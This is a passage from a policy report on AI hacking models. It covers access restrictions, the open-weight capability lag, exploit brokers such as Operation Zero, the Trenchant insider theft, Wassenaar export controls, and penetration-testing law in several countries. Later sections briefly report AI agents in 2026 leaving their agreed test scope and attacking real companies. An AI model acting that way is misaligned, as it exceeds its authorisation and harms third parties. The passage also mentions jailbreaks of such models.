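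This proposal is fairly practical because a range can contain real software. Anthropic searched for zero-days in a container with a copy of each project and no internet connection. The proposal works well for code that anyone can copy, but less well for a company's live network, which has forgotten accounts and odd connections and can be copied only in part.

After the incidents of July 2026, much depends on the audit, which would have to test the outbound connections before every run and not just inspect the design once. Even a perfect range would confine only the agent's actions. Its developer would still have to protect the weights from theft and decide who may run the agent, which raises the question of gatekeepers again. Making an agent that can only defend may also be difficult, because Carlini and colleagues found that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching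 and exploiting flaws.

### How much time restriction buys

Restricting a model gives defenders a lead only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most because no company can vet their users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

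Two groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for recent models in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a tracking page run by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. The two used different tests, so the slightly longer October figure is not evidence that the gap has widened since July.

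Adding Epoch AI's lag to each release date gives a rough idea of when open-weight models should catch up:

| Model | First release | Expected open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Early October to early November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Early March to early April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Mid-May to mid-June 2027 |

These dates are uncertain, because a typical lag may not apply to an unusually large jump like Mythos Preview, and a model can match another on a test but not in a real attack. The first date has some support. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a newer model in the same family as GLM-5.2, had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published in the source code but not yet shipped to users. In April, Carlini and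 colleagues had reported Mythos Preview doing similar work on the Linux kernel, in one case for under $2,000 in less than a day. The targets were different, but this kind of work had become available to anyone in under seven months.

Six or seven months is long enough for some repairs but not others. If Anthropic reported a flaw on the day Glasswing began, the 135-day limit ran out on 20 August, well before open-weight models were expected to catch up. If an organisation joined on 2 June and reported a flaw that day, the same limit would run out on 15 October, when an open-weight equivalent may already exist. Users then have to install the update. The GLM 5.3 result suggests that this stage is more dangerous than it used to be, because attackers can now use a published fix to work out, at little expense, how to attack machines that do not yet have it.

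Restriction may also lengthen the lag a little, because competitors can more easily train their models on a better model's answers when that model is on general sale. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2, according to Mowshowitz, but nobody has measured how much difference such protections make.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded as early as June that nobody could any longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That is probably right over a year or two, but the delay from restricting access was still useful, since Mozilla used its first weeks to fix 271 flaws. The delay was less useful against the attacks that Britain's NCSC described in the autumn. Those attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and fixing flaws in a browser does not protect an organisation from, for example, the use of an exposed password.

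On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. That period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so it has barely begun. OpenAI got there sooner, releasing GPT-6 Astra three months after the forecast. Its description of Astra's capabilities is close to Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview. OpenAI was not far behind in the spring, when GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks and Mythos Preview solved 157.

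OpenAI is only one rival, though, not "many", and it did add safeguards. The rest of the forecast depends mainly on the developers of open-weight models, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests a date for them at or slightly before the start of Anthropic's range. If the forecast was wrong, it probably overestimated how much time defenders had.

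## Exploit brokers and export controls

Governments were buying secret exploits long before AI developers had to decide who could use a hacking model. Exploit brokers supply many of them and sell mostly to intelligence agencies, police and armed forces. Export controls are the main laws that governments have adapted to this trade. They work best when an identifiable seller sends an identifiable product across a border, so they are poorly suited to an AI model that writes exploits on request.

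### What a secret flaw is worth

Vupen, a French company, was one of the first to sell exploits openly to governments. In March 2012 its researchers broke into Google's Chrome browser at a hacking contest. Google was offering $60,000 for the details of such an attack. Vupen's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, told Forbes he would not share them even for $1 million, because he wanted to keep the flaw for his customers.

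Forbes also published a price list that month, based on interviews with people in the trade. Bekrar later founded Zerodium, which advertised its prices on its website. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, also advertised its prices on its website, and TechCrunch reported its new prices in 2024. According to Lawfare, the Russian company Operation Zero claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

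| Date | Source of the price | Price for a phone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Forbes list | $100,000 to $250,000 for an iPhone |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | Up to $2 million for an iPhone |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Up to $2.5 million for an Android phone |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Up to $20 million for some phones |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone |

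The later figures are advertised prices, usually for a complete attack that takes over a phone without any action by its owner, and they are weak evidence of what sellers normally receive. Still, prices have risen steeply, partly because phones have become harder to attack, so a working exploit now often needs several flaws.

The price also depends on secrecy. The victim may notice an exploit each time it is used, and once the software maker learns of the flaw and patches it, the exploit starts to lose its value. A buyer will therefore pay more to be the only customer. For example, a Russian developer sold an exploit for Adobe's Flash software to Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, for $45,000 in three monthly instalments. That price did not include exclusive rights, for which the developer expected several times as much. The security researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich found the details in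 Hacking Team emails leaked in 2015.

Paying in instalments protects the buyer, who can stop paying if a patch appears. It also gives the researcher a financial reason to hope the flaw stays unfixed. A researcher who reports the flaw to the product's maker may earn a reward, but usually has to give up the broker's money. Some makers have raised their rewards substantially, and Apple's top reward has been $2 million since October 2025. But a maker pays only once for a flaw, while a broker can sell it to several governments unless the first has paid for exclusivity.

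Defenders of the trade argue that police and spies need a way into the devices of dangerous people, and that buying an exploit for a few targets is better than forcing makers to weaken everyone's security. In 2016 the FBI used a tool made by Azimuth Security, a small Australian company, to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to the perpetrator of a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, which sells hacking tools to the American government and close allies and is a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris.

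### The theft at Trenchant

Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager, stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution on top of the $1.3 million, though prosecutors had wanted $35 million.

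*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, draws on court documents and gives the fullest account of how Williams did it. He contacted Operation Zero in April 2022 under a false name and agreed a price of $240,000 for the first component. The broker would pay him more once it had confirmed that the exploit worked, and more again for updates, such as a way past a patch from the software's maker. In November 2023 he agreed to sell a second component for $2 million. Two months earlier, Operation Zero had advertised prices of up to $20 million, but nobody outside the case can properly compare the two figures because prosecutors have not said what the component attacked.

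The contracts promised about $4 million in total, and Williams received about $1.3 million of it. The broker had therefore held back roughly two thirds of the money until Williams delivered support and updates.

Trenchant stored its code on an air-gapped network, which kept out remote attackers. But Williams had "super user" access and could see all the network's data, activity and logs, which gave him a good view of what the company's detection systems recorded. He admitted copying the code onto a portable device.

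Trenchant learned of the thefts only when the FBI told it in October 2024, two and a half years after they began, that a foreign broker had some of its products. The company opened an internal inquiry and had Williams, whom it had just promoted, supervise the person conducting it. It then fired one of his subordinates, and prosecutors say that Williams stood by while the man took the blame. Williams signed his last contract with the broker in June 2025, during the FBI's investigation, and kept dealing with it after agents had interviewed him. He confessed on 6 August, when agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts.

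Limiting what one trusted person could do would have protected Trenchant better than vetting. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and earned more than $775,000 in 2024, so vetting was unlikely to flag him. Trenchant could have required a second person to approve every copy that left the network, and given the logs to someone with no access to the tools. It could also have had an outsider run the inquiry, since the people with the widest access are the obvious suspects in such a leak.

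A developer with a store of AI-written exploits needs the same controls and could lose more. Williams sold eight components in just over three years, while GPT-6 Cyber wrote hundreds of working exploits in one OpenAI test. These exploits targeted known vulnerabilities, so each was probably worth much less than one of Trenchant's, but a single employee might be able to copy all of them at once.

Trenchant also faced a harder choice after the theft than FireEye did, because FireEye's stolen tools contained no zero-days. A company that sells secret exploits would destroy its own products by telling software makers about the flaws those exploits use. The public cannot tell whether anyone has fixed the flaws, because prosecutors have not named the software.

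On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, whose legal name is Matrix LLC, and on its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that this was the first use of a law against the theft of American intellectual property. The Treasury's announcement, reposted on a security forum as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, also covers five associated people and companies. Such sanctions freeze the targets' US assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. They may have little effect on a Russian company with Russian customers, but they could deter researchers elsewhere from selling to it.

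Sanctions came too late to contain the stolen code. Before they were imposed, Williams had discovered that a broker in South Korea was selling some of the code he had sold to Operation Zero, and he kept selling. Exclusive contracts are hard to enforce in such sales because both parties are hiding them.

Prosecutors charged Williams with theft, not with breaking export rules. His lawyer told the court that the tools were commercial products that Trenchant could sell to any customer without government permission. The court did not have to decide whether this was true, but the main export rules for hacking tools do leave out most exploits.

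### What Wassenaar controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States, Russia and most members of the European Union, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. Each country puts the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license.

In 2013 the group added controls related to "intrusion software". It defined this as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and which then takes or changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. An exploit can easily meet this definition. However, the group did not put intrusion software itself on the list. It controlled two things connected with it:

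- systems and software specially designed to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, or to communicate with it
- technology, meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software

Happe and colleagues write that the export controls classify intrusion software itself as a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, reads the controls more narrowly in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). It says an unpublished exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item, though a military one may fall under separate weapons rules. A customer could therefore need a licence to buy the console that controls the spyware on people's phones, but not to buy the exploit that first breaks into the phones.

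Security researchers objected most to the second control. A researcher who finds a flaw has to explain it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. If the explanation covers how an exploit works, it could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher would then need a licence to share the information needed to stop an attack, even though the rules did not control the exploit itself.

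The bureau proposed an American version in May 2015 that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. It received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the categories were too broad, that licensing would burden legitimate work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Security companies also worried about penetration testing products and automatically updating antivirus programs. In 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, told the industry that the United States would not implement the controls as written, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar.

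The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the changes that the Wassenaar Arrangement published in December 2017. The control on software now refers to "command and control", which describes tools for running an attack more precisely than the old wording did. Tools that only deliver ordinary updates are exempt. The most important change exempts technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. A researcher can now report a flaw to a foreign software maker, and include the exploit and an explanation of both, without a licence if the purpose is to fix the flaw.

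### The American and European rules

The United States adopted the revised controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022, and made final changes that May. The rules do not cover published software and technology, or most exploits. Exporters of controlled tools need a licence unless an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports applies.

The exception covers most sales to most countries. It does not cover sales to governments in countries that raise security or weapons concerns for the United States, or to most private buyers in a smaller group of countries that includes China and Russia. The rules for that smaller group are looser for banks, insurers, hospitals, subsidiaries of American companies, and people who are fixing a flaw or responding to an attack. The exception does not cover any sale if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system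 without its owner's permission.

That last condition, the ban on unauthorised use, originally had a gap. Much penetration testing software uses encryption, and the government licenses encryption products under older rules with their own exceptions, so a seller could have escaped the ban by adding encryption to a tool. The bureau closed the gap in May 2022 by adding the same condition to the encryption exception (Federal Register, 2022).

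One company still objected that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them, which would discourage collaboration. The bureau agreed that such checks would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement. Others pointed out that researchers often share exploit techniques without a particular flaw to fix, and that the exemption does not cover this. The bureau replied that much of what they shared was not controlled in the first place.

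The European Union adopted the 2013 controls at the end of 2014. Its current law, Regulation 2021/821, keeps the Wassenaar list and also requires a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters who learn of such a risk through their own checks must notify the authorities. The American rule depends mainly on who the buyer is and whether the target's owner has agreed, while the European one also depends on how the buyer's government treats people.

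### What the controls have achieved

The best public evidence that the controls can restrain a seller comes from spyware companies, which sell complete systems and not just exploits. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company had to seek approval for each sale outside the EU. German investigators searched FinFisher's offices in 2020, and the company became insolvent in 2022. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

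These cases came years after journalists and researchers began reporting that repressive governments were using both companies' products, and Italy acted only after a hacker had published Hacking Team's internal files. There is much less evidence that the controls have prevented sales of individual exploits, which is unsurprising if the controls mostly don't cover exploits. Brokers can also work from countries outside the 42 that agreed on the control list, such as the United Arab Emirates, where Crowdfense is based. Russia is one of the 42, but a Russian company still openly advertised exploits to the Russian government.

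The harm to honest researchers is easier to see. In 2015 HP withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Japan, where researchers would have shown their exploits to the makers, because complying with the Wassenaar rules was legally difficult. The 2017 exemptions were meant to solve such problems. When the bureau asked for comments on its new rule in 2021, it received 12, compared with almost 300 in 2015, which suggests that the revisions had met most of the objections.

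### Keeping, reporting and buying flaws

Export controls do not affect what a government does with the flaws it already holds. In the United States, agencies take them to the vulnerabilities equities process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. A board of officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments weighs how useful a flaw is for spying against how much damage it could do to Americans if someone else found it, and decides whether to tell the product's maker. In its first public report, the government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept, so outsiders cannot work out how often the board chooses secrecy.

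A broker can keep a flaw out of the process by selling the use of a tool while withholding the technical details. After the FBI unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone, it said that it could not submit the flaw for review because it had paid only to use a tool and had not bought those details. EternalBlue shows that decisions about whether to disclose a flaw can have serious consequences.

Since September 2021, China has required software companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The same regulation restricts publishing a flaw before a patch is ready and forbids sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after its staff reported a very serious flaw in the logging software Log4j to the software's maintainers without promptly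 telling the ministry.

The rule could speed up repairs, since it gives officials early warning and puts pressure on companies to respond, but it also gives the state a supply of unpatched flaws. A 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares reports with bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft has suggested that the rule contributed to Chinese state-backed hackers' increased use of zero-days, although it could not show that particular attacks came from these reports. The rule is a problem for a developer whose AI system finds hundreds of flaws, because reporting a flaw to a company in China starts the 48-hour clock, and the Chinese government may then learn of it long before users have a patch.

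The Pall Mall Process aims to change how governments buy hacking tools. Britain and France launched it in London in February 2024, and more than 20 governments endorsed its code of practice for states in Paris in April 2025. The code is organised around accountability, precision, oversight and transparency, and it encourages governments to use their purchasing power to favour responsible suppliers. It is voluntary, and buyers such as the Russian government do not take part. Even so, it addresses government purchasing, which export controls mostly miss. Governments provide most of the brokers' income and can refuse to buy from a company that also sells to their enemies.

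### When a model writes the exploit

Someone who gets an exploit from an AI model may not need a broker, and the exchange may not look like an export. How far American export rules apply depends on whether the user gets the model's output, uses the model on its developer's servers, or holds a copy of the weights.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing export control law can cover model outputs. The rules for both weapons and dual-use technology define controlled information by its content, so it does not matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The article concludes that a company that runs its own closed model is probably the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability is strict, so a company would not automatically escape it by showing that a user had jailbroken the model.

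A company also cannot rely on the exemption for published information. A reply to one user is not publication, and a model can combine scattered public facts into something that nobody has published. The Law Reform Institute, which carried out the research behind the article, tested models from four American developers with plain questions about military technology. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need an export licence. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate.

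Under the Commerce Department's 2022 reading of the Wassenaar controls, a finished exploit is not controlled as a cybersecurity item, but unpublished information on how to develop one can be. If that reading extends to AI, a developer might need no licence when its model gives a foreign customer a working exploit, but might need one when it provides instructions for writing the exploit. The department's guidance predates these systems and does not address whether it applies to them, or whether an AI agent built for hacking counts as software specially designed to generate intrusion software, which would make the agent itself subject to control.

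The position on hosted access changed abruptly in June 2026. In 2022 the bureau advised penetration testers that running their software from a US server was not an export and that its rules do not control services. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the rules were built for separate transfers of identifiable items, and that it is unclear whether the export here was the models' weights, their replies or their ability to produce them.

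The two decisions may be compatible, since a tester in the United States keeps control of the software, while a foreign customer of Anthropic gives the model instructions and receives what it writes. Outsiders cannot check whether the bureau reasoned this way, because nobody has published the letter. The reason for the order is also disputed. Officials acted after another company reported a jailbreak of Mythos, which Anthropic considered a narrow misunderstanding and one researcher described as defensive work. The order did not keep this family of models off the market for long. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals.

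Hoefer sees two possible grounds for such orders. The government could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something not available elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. The first would produce few restrictions, but officials would need detailed and current knowledge of every rival model. The second is simpler to apply and could cover almost every leading model. Supporters of the second can point out that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues against the order, noting that China says it already has programs that find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. If that is true, the order denied China very little and gave foreign customers a reason to choose suppliers that Washington cannot switch off.

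Model weights come closest to a traditional export, since someone can copy them and carry them abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule exempted published weights, and American export law generally does not restrict published software. The Just Security article does not analyse open-weight models, on the grounds that they raise separate issues.

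Export controls are strongest against companies that already know their customers and can close an account, and weakest where regulators have no one to give orders to. Cheap exploits could also reduce what brokers earn, which the controls have not managed to do, because exclusive rights to a flaw are worth less if AI makes it more likely that someone else will find it. The published prices stop in 2024, too early to show whether buyers have begun to pay less.

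## How penetration testing is authorised and licensed

Whether a penetration test is legal depends mainly on whether the target's owner agreed to it. A company can hire someone to break into its own server, but using the same exploit on a stranger's server is usually a crime. Many countries let anyone sell penetration tests as long as the target's owner consents. Singapore also requires sellers to hold a licence, and the European Union requires its most important financial firms to undergo supervised tests. Lawmakers designed these rules for human testers, and some fit AI agents better than others.

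### Permission from someone entitled to give it

Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is a crime to make a computer do something in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act defines access as unauthorised when the person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does. A tester therefore needs consent for each kind of access the test involves, from someone who controls it.

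A German court fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a database that belonged to his client's supplier, Modern Solution. The client could let him examine its own systems but could not give consent for its supplier's. He was solving a problem for the client when he found a password in the Modern Solution software it used. He used the password to open the database and saw data belonging to many other customers. heise online's *CCC* identifies the offence as unauthorised access to data, under section 202a of the German criminal code.

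The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers access "without authorization" and access that exceeds authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second category by ruling that a police officer who took money to search a licence plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The Justice Department revised its charging policy on 19 May 2022, and Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects several of the changes to that ruling.

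Under the policy in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the US Department of Justice's manual, prosecutors may charge someone with access without authorisation only if nobody entitled to permit the access had done so and the person knew the facts that made it unauthorised. A boundary within a single computer generally counts only if code or configuration enforces it. A tester who works outside the agreed hours has therefore broken a contract but probably not the Act itself. One who knowingly moves on to another company's server has no authorisation there.

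The policy also says prosecutors should decline to charge good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and mainly for the benefit of users' security. But the policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a victim from suing.

Both countries' laws depend on what a person knew, which makes them hard to apply to an AI agent that strays outside its test. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* advises British prosecutors that recklessness about whether access is authorised is not enough to prove the offence of unauthorised access. The more serious offence of impairing a computer can involve recklessness about the damage, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Someone who starts a test believing that it is sealed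 off from the internet probably commits neither offence, even if that belief is careless. This is probably true even if the model recognises a system as real, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, because a model is not a person in law. A victim could still sue for negligence, where carelessness can be enough.

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

Human testers can also be unsure whose permission they need. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security* reports that authorities caught two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, inside the Dallas County Courthouse shortly after midnight that September.

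DeMercurio and Wynn had written authorisation from the Judicial Branch. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and had them arrested. He argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state could not authorise anyone to break into it.

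The permitted methods were also in dispute. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) states that the client had authorised physical testing at five locations. According to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, the rules of engagement expressly allowed lockpicking if it caused no significant damage. But SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes the Judicial Branch as saying it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. Press reports that autumn said that one contract document limited tests to weekday daytimes while another allowed evenings.

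The testers spent about 20 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors reduced the felony burglary charge to trespassing in October 2019 and dropped the case in January 2020. The men sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. They settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026.

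De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. The settlement is good evidence that the county did not want to defend the arrests at trial, but no court decided whether the state could consent to a break-in at a county building. The 2022 federal policy would not have helped the testers, because they were charged under state law.

The client could have avoided most of this by getting the county's signature and telling one senior county official about the test in advance. Companies testing AI agents have a similar problem with equipment they rent or share, since the customer of a cloud service can't necessarily consent for the provider. The Iowa testers could at least show the police a letter and give them someone to call. An agent that enters a stranger's network usually leaves only suspicious traffic, so the owner can't quickly find out that the traffic came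 from a test or whom to ask to stop it.

### Laws against supplying hacking tools

Some countries also punish people who make or supply the tools. Section 3A of the British Act covers anyone who makes or supplies an article, including software, intending it for computer crime, or who supplies one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

Most testing tools are also useful to criminals, so a supplier's liability depends heavily on the word "likely", which the Act does not define. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the tool does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it, for example by sending it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals rather than posting it openly. Wide legitimate use and sale through normal channels count in the supplier's favour. The offence also requires the supplier to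 have believed that misuse was likely, and suspicion is not enough.

This gives AI developers a legal reason, as well as safety reasons, to vet the users of their hacking models. It also means a supplier's legal position can weaken over time. The first release of a framework like Artex might be defensible, but someone who sells copies after the FBI has described its use in crimes would find it harder to deny that they believed misuse was likely.

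Germany's equivalent, section 202c, dates from 2007. As quoted in the *Positionspapier* (2024) of Partei des Fortschritts, a small political party, it covers anyone who prepares a data offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. The maximum sentence is again two years. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court read the section narrowly, ruling that a program must have been designed for crime, not merely be suitable for it. Security researchers remain uneasy, and in a Lobbyregister entry, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026), the German Informatics Society complains that the section leaves researchers to show that their work is legitimate.

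The German justice ministry's 2024 draft law sought to separate security research clearly from crime by exempting it from section 202a under certain conditions (BMJ (2024)). heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* explains that the draft deliberately left section 202c unchanged because someone preparing for lawful research would not be preparing a crime. Parliament never passed the draft. heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the current ministry is studying a new version and could not give a timetable. In August 2026 the Informatics Society published its own proposals, based on workshops with researchers, carmakers and civil society groups (Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026)). Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, still described the reform as overdue.

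British reform is a little further along. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that on 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws. In May 2026, people briefed on the plan told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would also have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, held by about 300 people, roughly 0.4% of the sector's workforce.

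The planned legal defence fits automated red teaming badly. Accredited researchers would have to do the tests personally, and the government had not settled whether an AI agent's work would count. Even if it did, the agent would have to stop before proving a flaw, and proving flaws is the main thing such systems add to ordinary scanning. The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Martin (2026) reported on 26 November, in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, that ministers expected to introduce the bill in 2027, so the details could still change. A tester with the owner's permission does not need this defence.

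### Singapore's licences

Singapore has required a licence to sell penetration tests since 11 April 2022. Its Cybersecurity Act covers companies and freelancers, including foreign ones that serve the Singapore market. A company that tests only its own systems, or those of a related company, does not need a licence. The government chose to regulate these businesses because they get deep access to their clients' systems and sensitive information.

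Applicants have to show that they are "fit and proper", which mainly concerns honesty, criminal convictions and financial soundness. For a company, the check also covers the senior people who run it. The law does not require each tester to pass a technical exam, and the government dropped an early proposal to license individual practitioners after consulting the industry.

Licensees must keep a record of each job for at least three years, including the client, the person who did the work, the date and the type of service. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore supervises them through a dedicated licensing office. The agency can suspend or revoke a licence, or impose a financial penalty of up to S$10,000 per breach, capped at S$50,000 in total. Selling tests without a licence can lead to a fine of up to S$50,000, two years in prison, or both.

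The Act defines penetration testing by the activity, so a firm that sells tests done by an AI agent would seem to need a licence like any other. It is less clear whether the firm needs one when the customer starts the agent. Happe and colleagues note that Amazon began selling on-demand penetration tests by an autonomous agent in March 2026. Such a product could count as a testing service or as software that customers use to test their own systems, and only the service would need a licence.

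The record-keeping rule is also incomplete, because it requires the name of the person who did the work but not the model, its version or its settings. After an incident, an investigator would need all three to work out whether the same agent had caused problems elsewhere.

### The EU's tests of financial firms

The EU regulates the firms that commission penetration tests more than it regulates the testers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires nearly all financial firms to test their systems. National or European authorities select the most important firms, including systemically important banks, central clearing houses and the largest payment firms, for threat-led penetration testing. In these tests, a red team imitates the attackers most likely to target the firm and works against its live systems. Each selected firm must normally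 undergo such a test at least every three years.

The detailed rules, which the European Commission adopted in 2025, require an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years of experience and at least two other members with two years each. The firm that supplies the team must have references from at least five earlier assignments, hold insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and either be certified or follow a formal code of conduct. Large banks supervised directly by the European Central Bank must use outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff under certain conditions.

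Most of the firm's employees, including its security team, do not know about the test. A small control team inside the firm manages it and can suspend it if it might cause damage. The authority approves the scope, assigns its own test managers and follows the work throughout. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Testers may not deliberately interrupt an important service, or extend the test to systems outside the scope without authorisation. Afterwards, they must securely delete captured passwords and keys and tell the firm which accounts they compromised.

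The firm then gives the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for fixing them and documents showing that the test followed the rules. If it did, the authority issues an attestation. Fines and other penalties depend on national law and fall mainly on the financial firm. A bad tester may lose the contract and future references, or be sued by the client.

These rules have no special provisions for AI testers. A qualified team can presumably use an agent as a tool, but the agent cannot replace one of the three people. This is a sensible minimum, but it does not ensure that anyone watches the agent closely. Happe and colleagues recommend that regulators use DORA and similar laws to require human oversight of these agents. They acknowledge that criminals would ignore the requirement, but expect it to encourage vendors to build oversight into their products.

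### Voluntary accreditation

In countries without licences, customers often rely on private accreditation. CREST, a non-profit founded in Britain in 2006, assesses testing companies' methods, staff checks and handling of client data, and requires the companies to follow a code of conduct. It also examines individual testers, who must renew their certificates every few years. Its strongest penalty is expulsion, which can lose a company the customers who hire only accredited firms. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a stricter scheme called CHECK for companies that test British government systems.

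CREST's core accreditation, like DORA's experience rules, covers companies and people. An AI agent could probably pass much of a technical exam by now, but passing would not show that it has restraint, which the models that attacked real companies in 2026 lacked despite their skill. To test for this, an accreditation for agents would need to include exercises that can be completed only by leaving the agreed scope. Anthropic has already built one such exercise for its own models. The accreditor would have to repeat the test for each new version, since several generations of models would be released before a three-year certificate expired.

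### Whether existing duties can cover AI agents

Happe and colleagues distinguish AI agents from older tools by what they call indeterminacy. An agent's actions are hard to predict or explain, its impact is open-ended, and almost anyone can use it.

Happe and colleagues concede that each of these has a precedent. A fuzzer may find almost anything, but it usually takes expertise to run, and its output is a list of crashes. An ordinary network scanner can do unpredictable harm to fragile equipment in a power plant, but few people can get physical access to the plant, and the rules of engagement limit what they may scan. In both cases, limits in one area compensate for uncertainty in another. They think the limits no longer compensate when all three change together.

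The argument is strongest for users. Licences, accreditation and contracts restrain only people who want to stay in business, and criminals already use agents without any of these. Honest new users may also cause harm, because they have skipped the long training that traditionally taught testers the profession's ethics as well as its techniques.

The objection that an agent's actions are hard to predict is weaker when a professional firm runs the agent for a known client. A human tester's actions are also hard to predict, and the profession deals with that through a written scope, supervision, insurance and a duty to stop. A firm can do the same for an agent, but it has to enforce the scope with technical limits, whereas it might have trusted an employee to obey. It can't deter an agent with the threat of dismissal or prison, and a mistake can spread through thousands of parallel runs before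 a supervisor notices.

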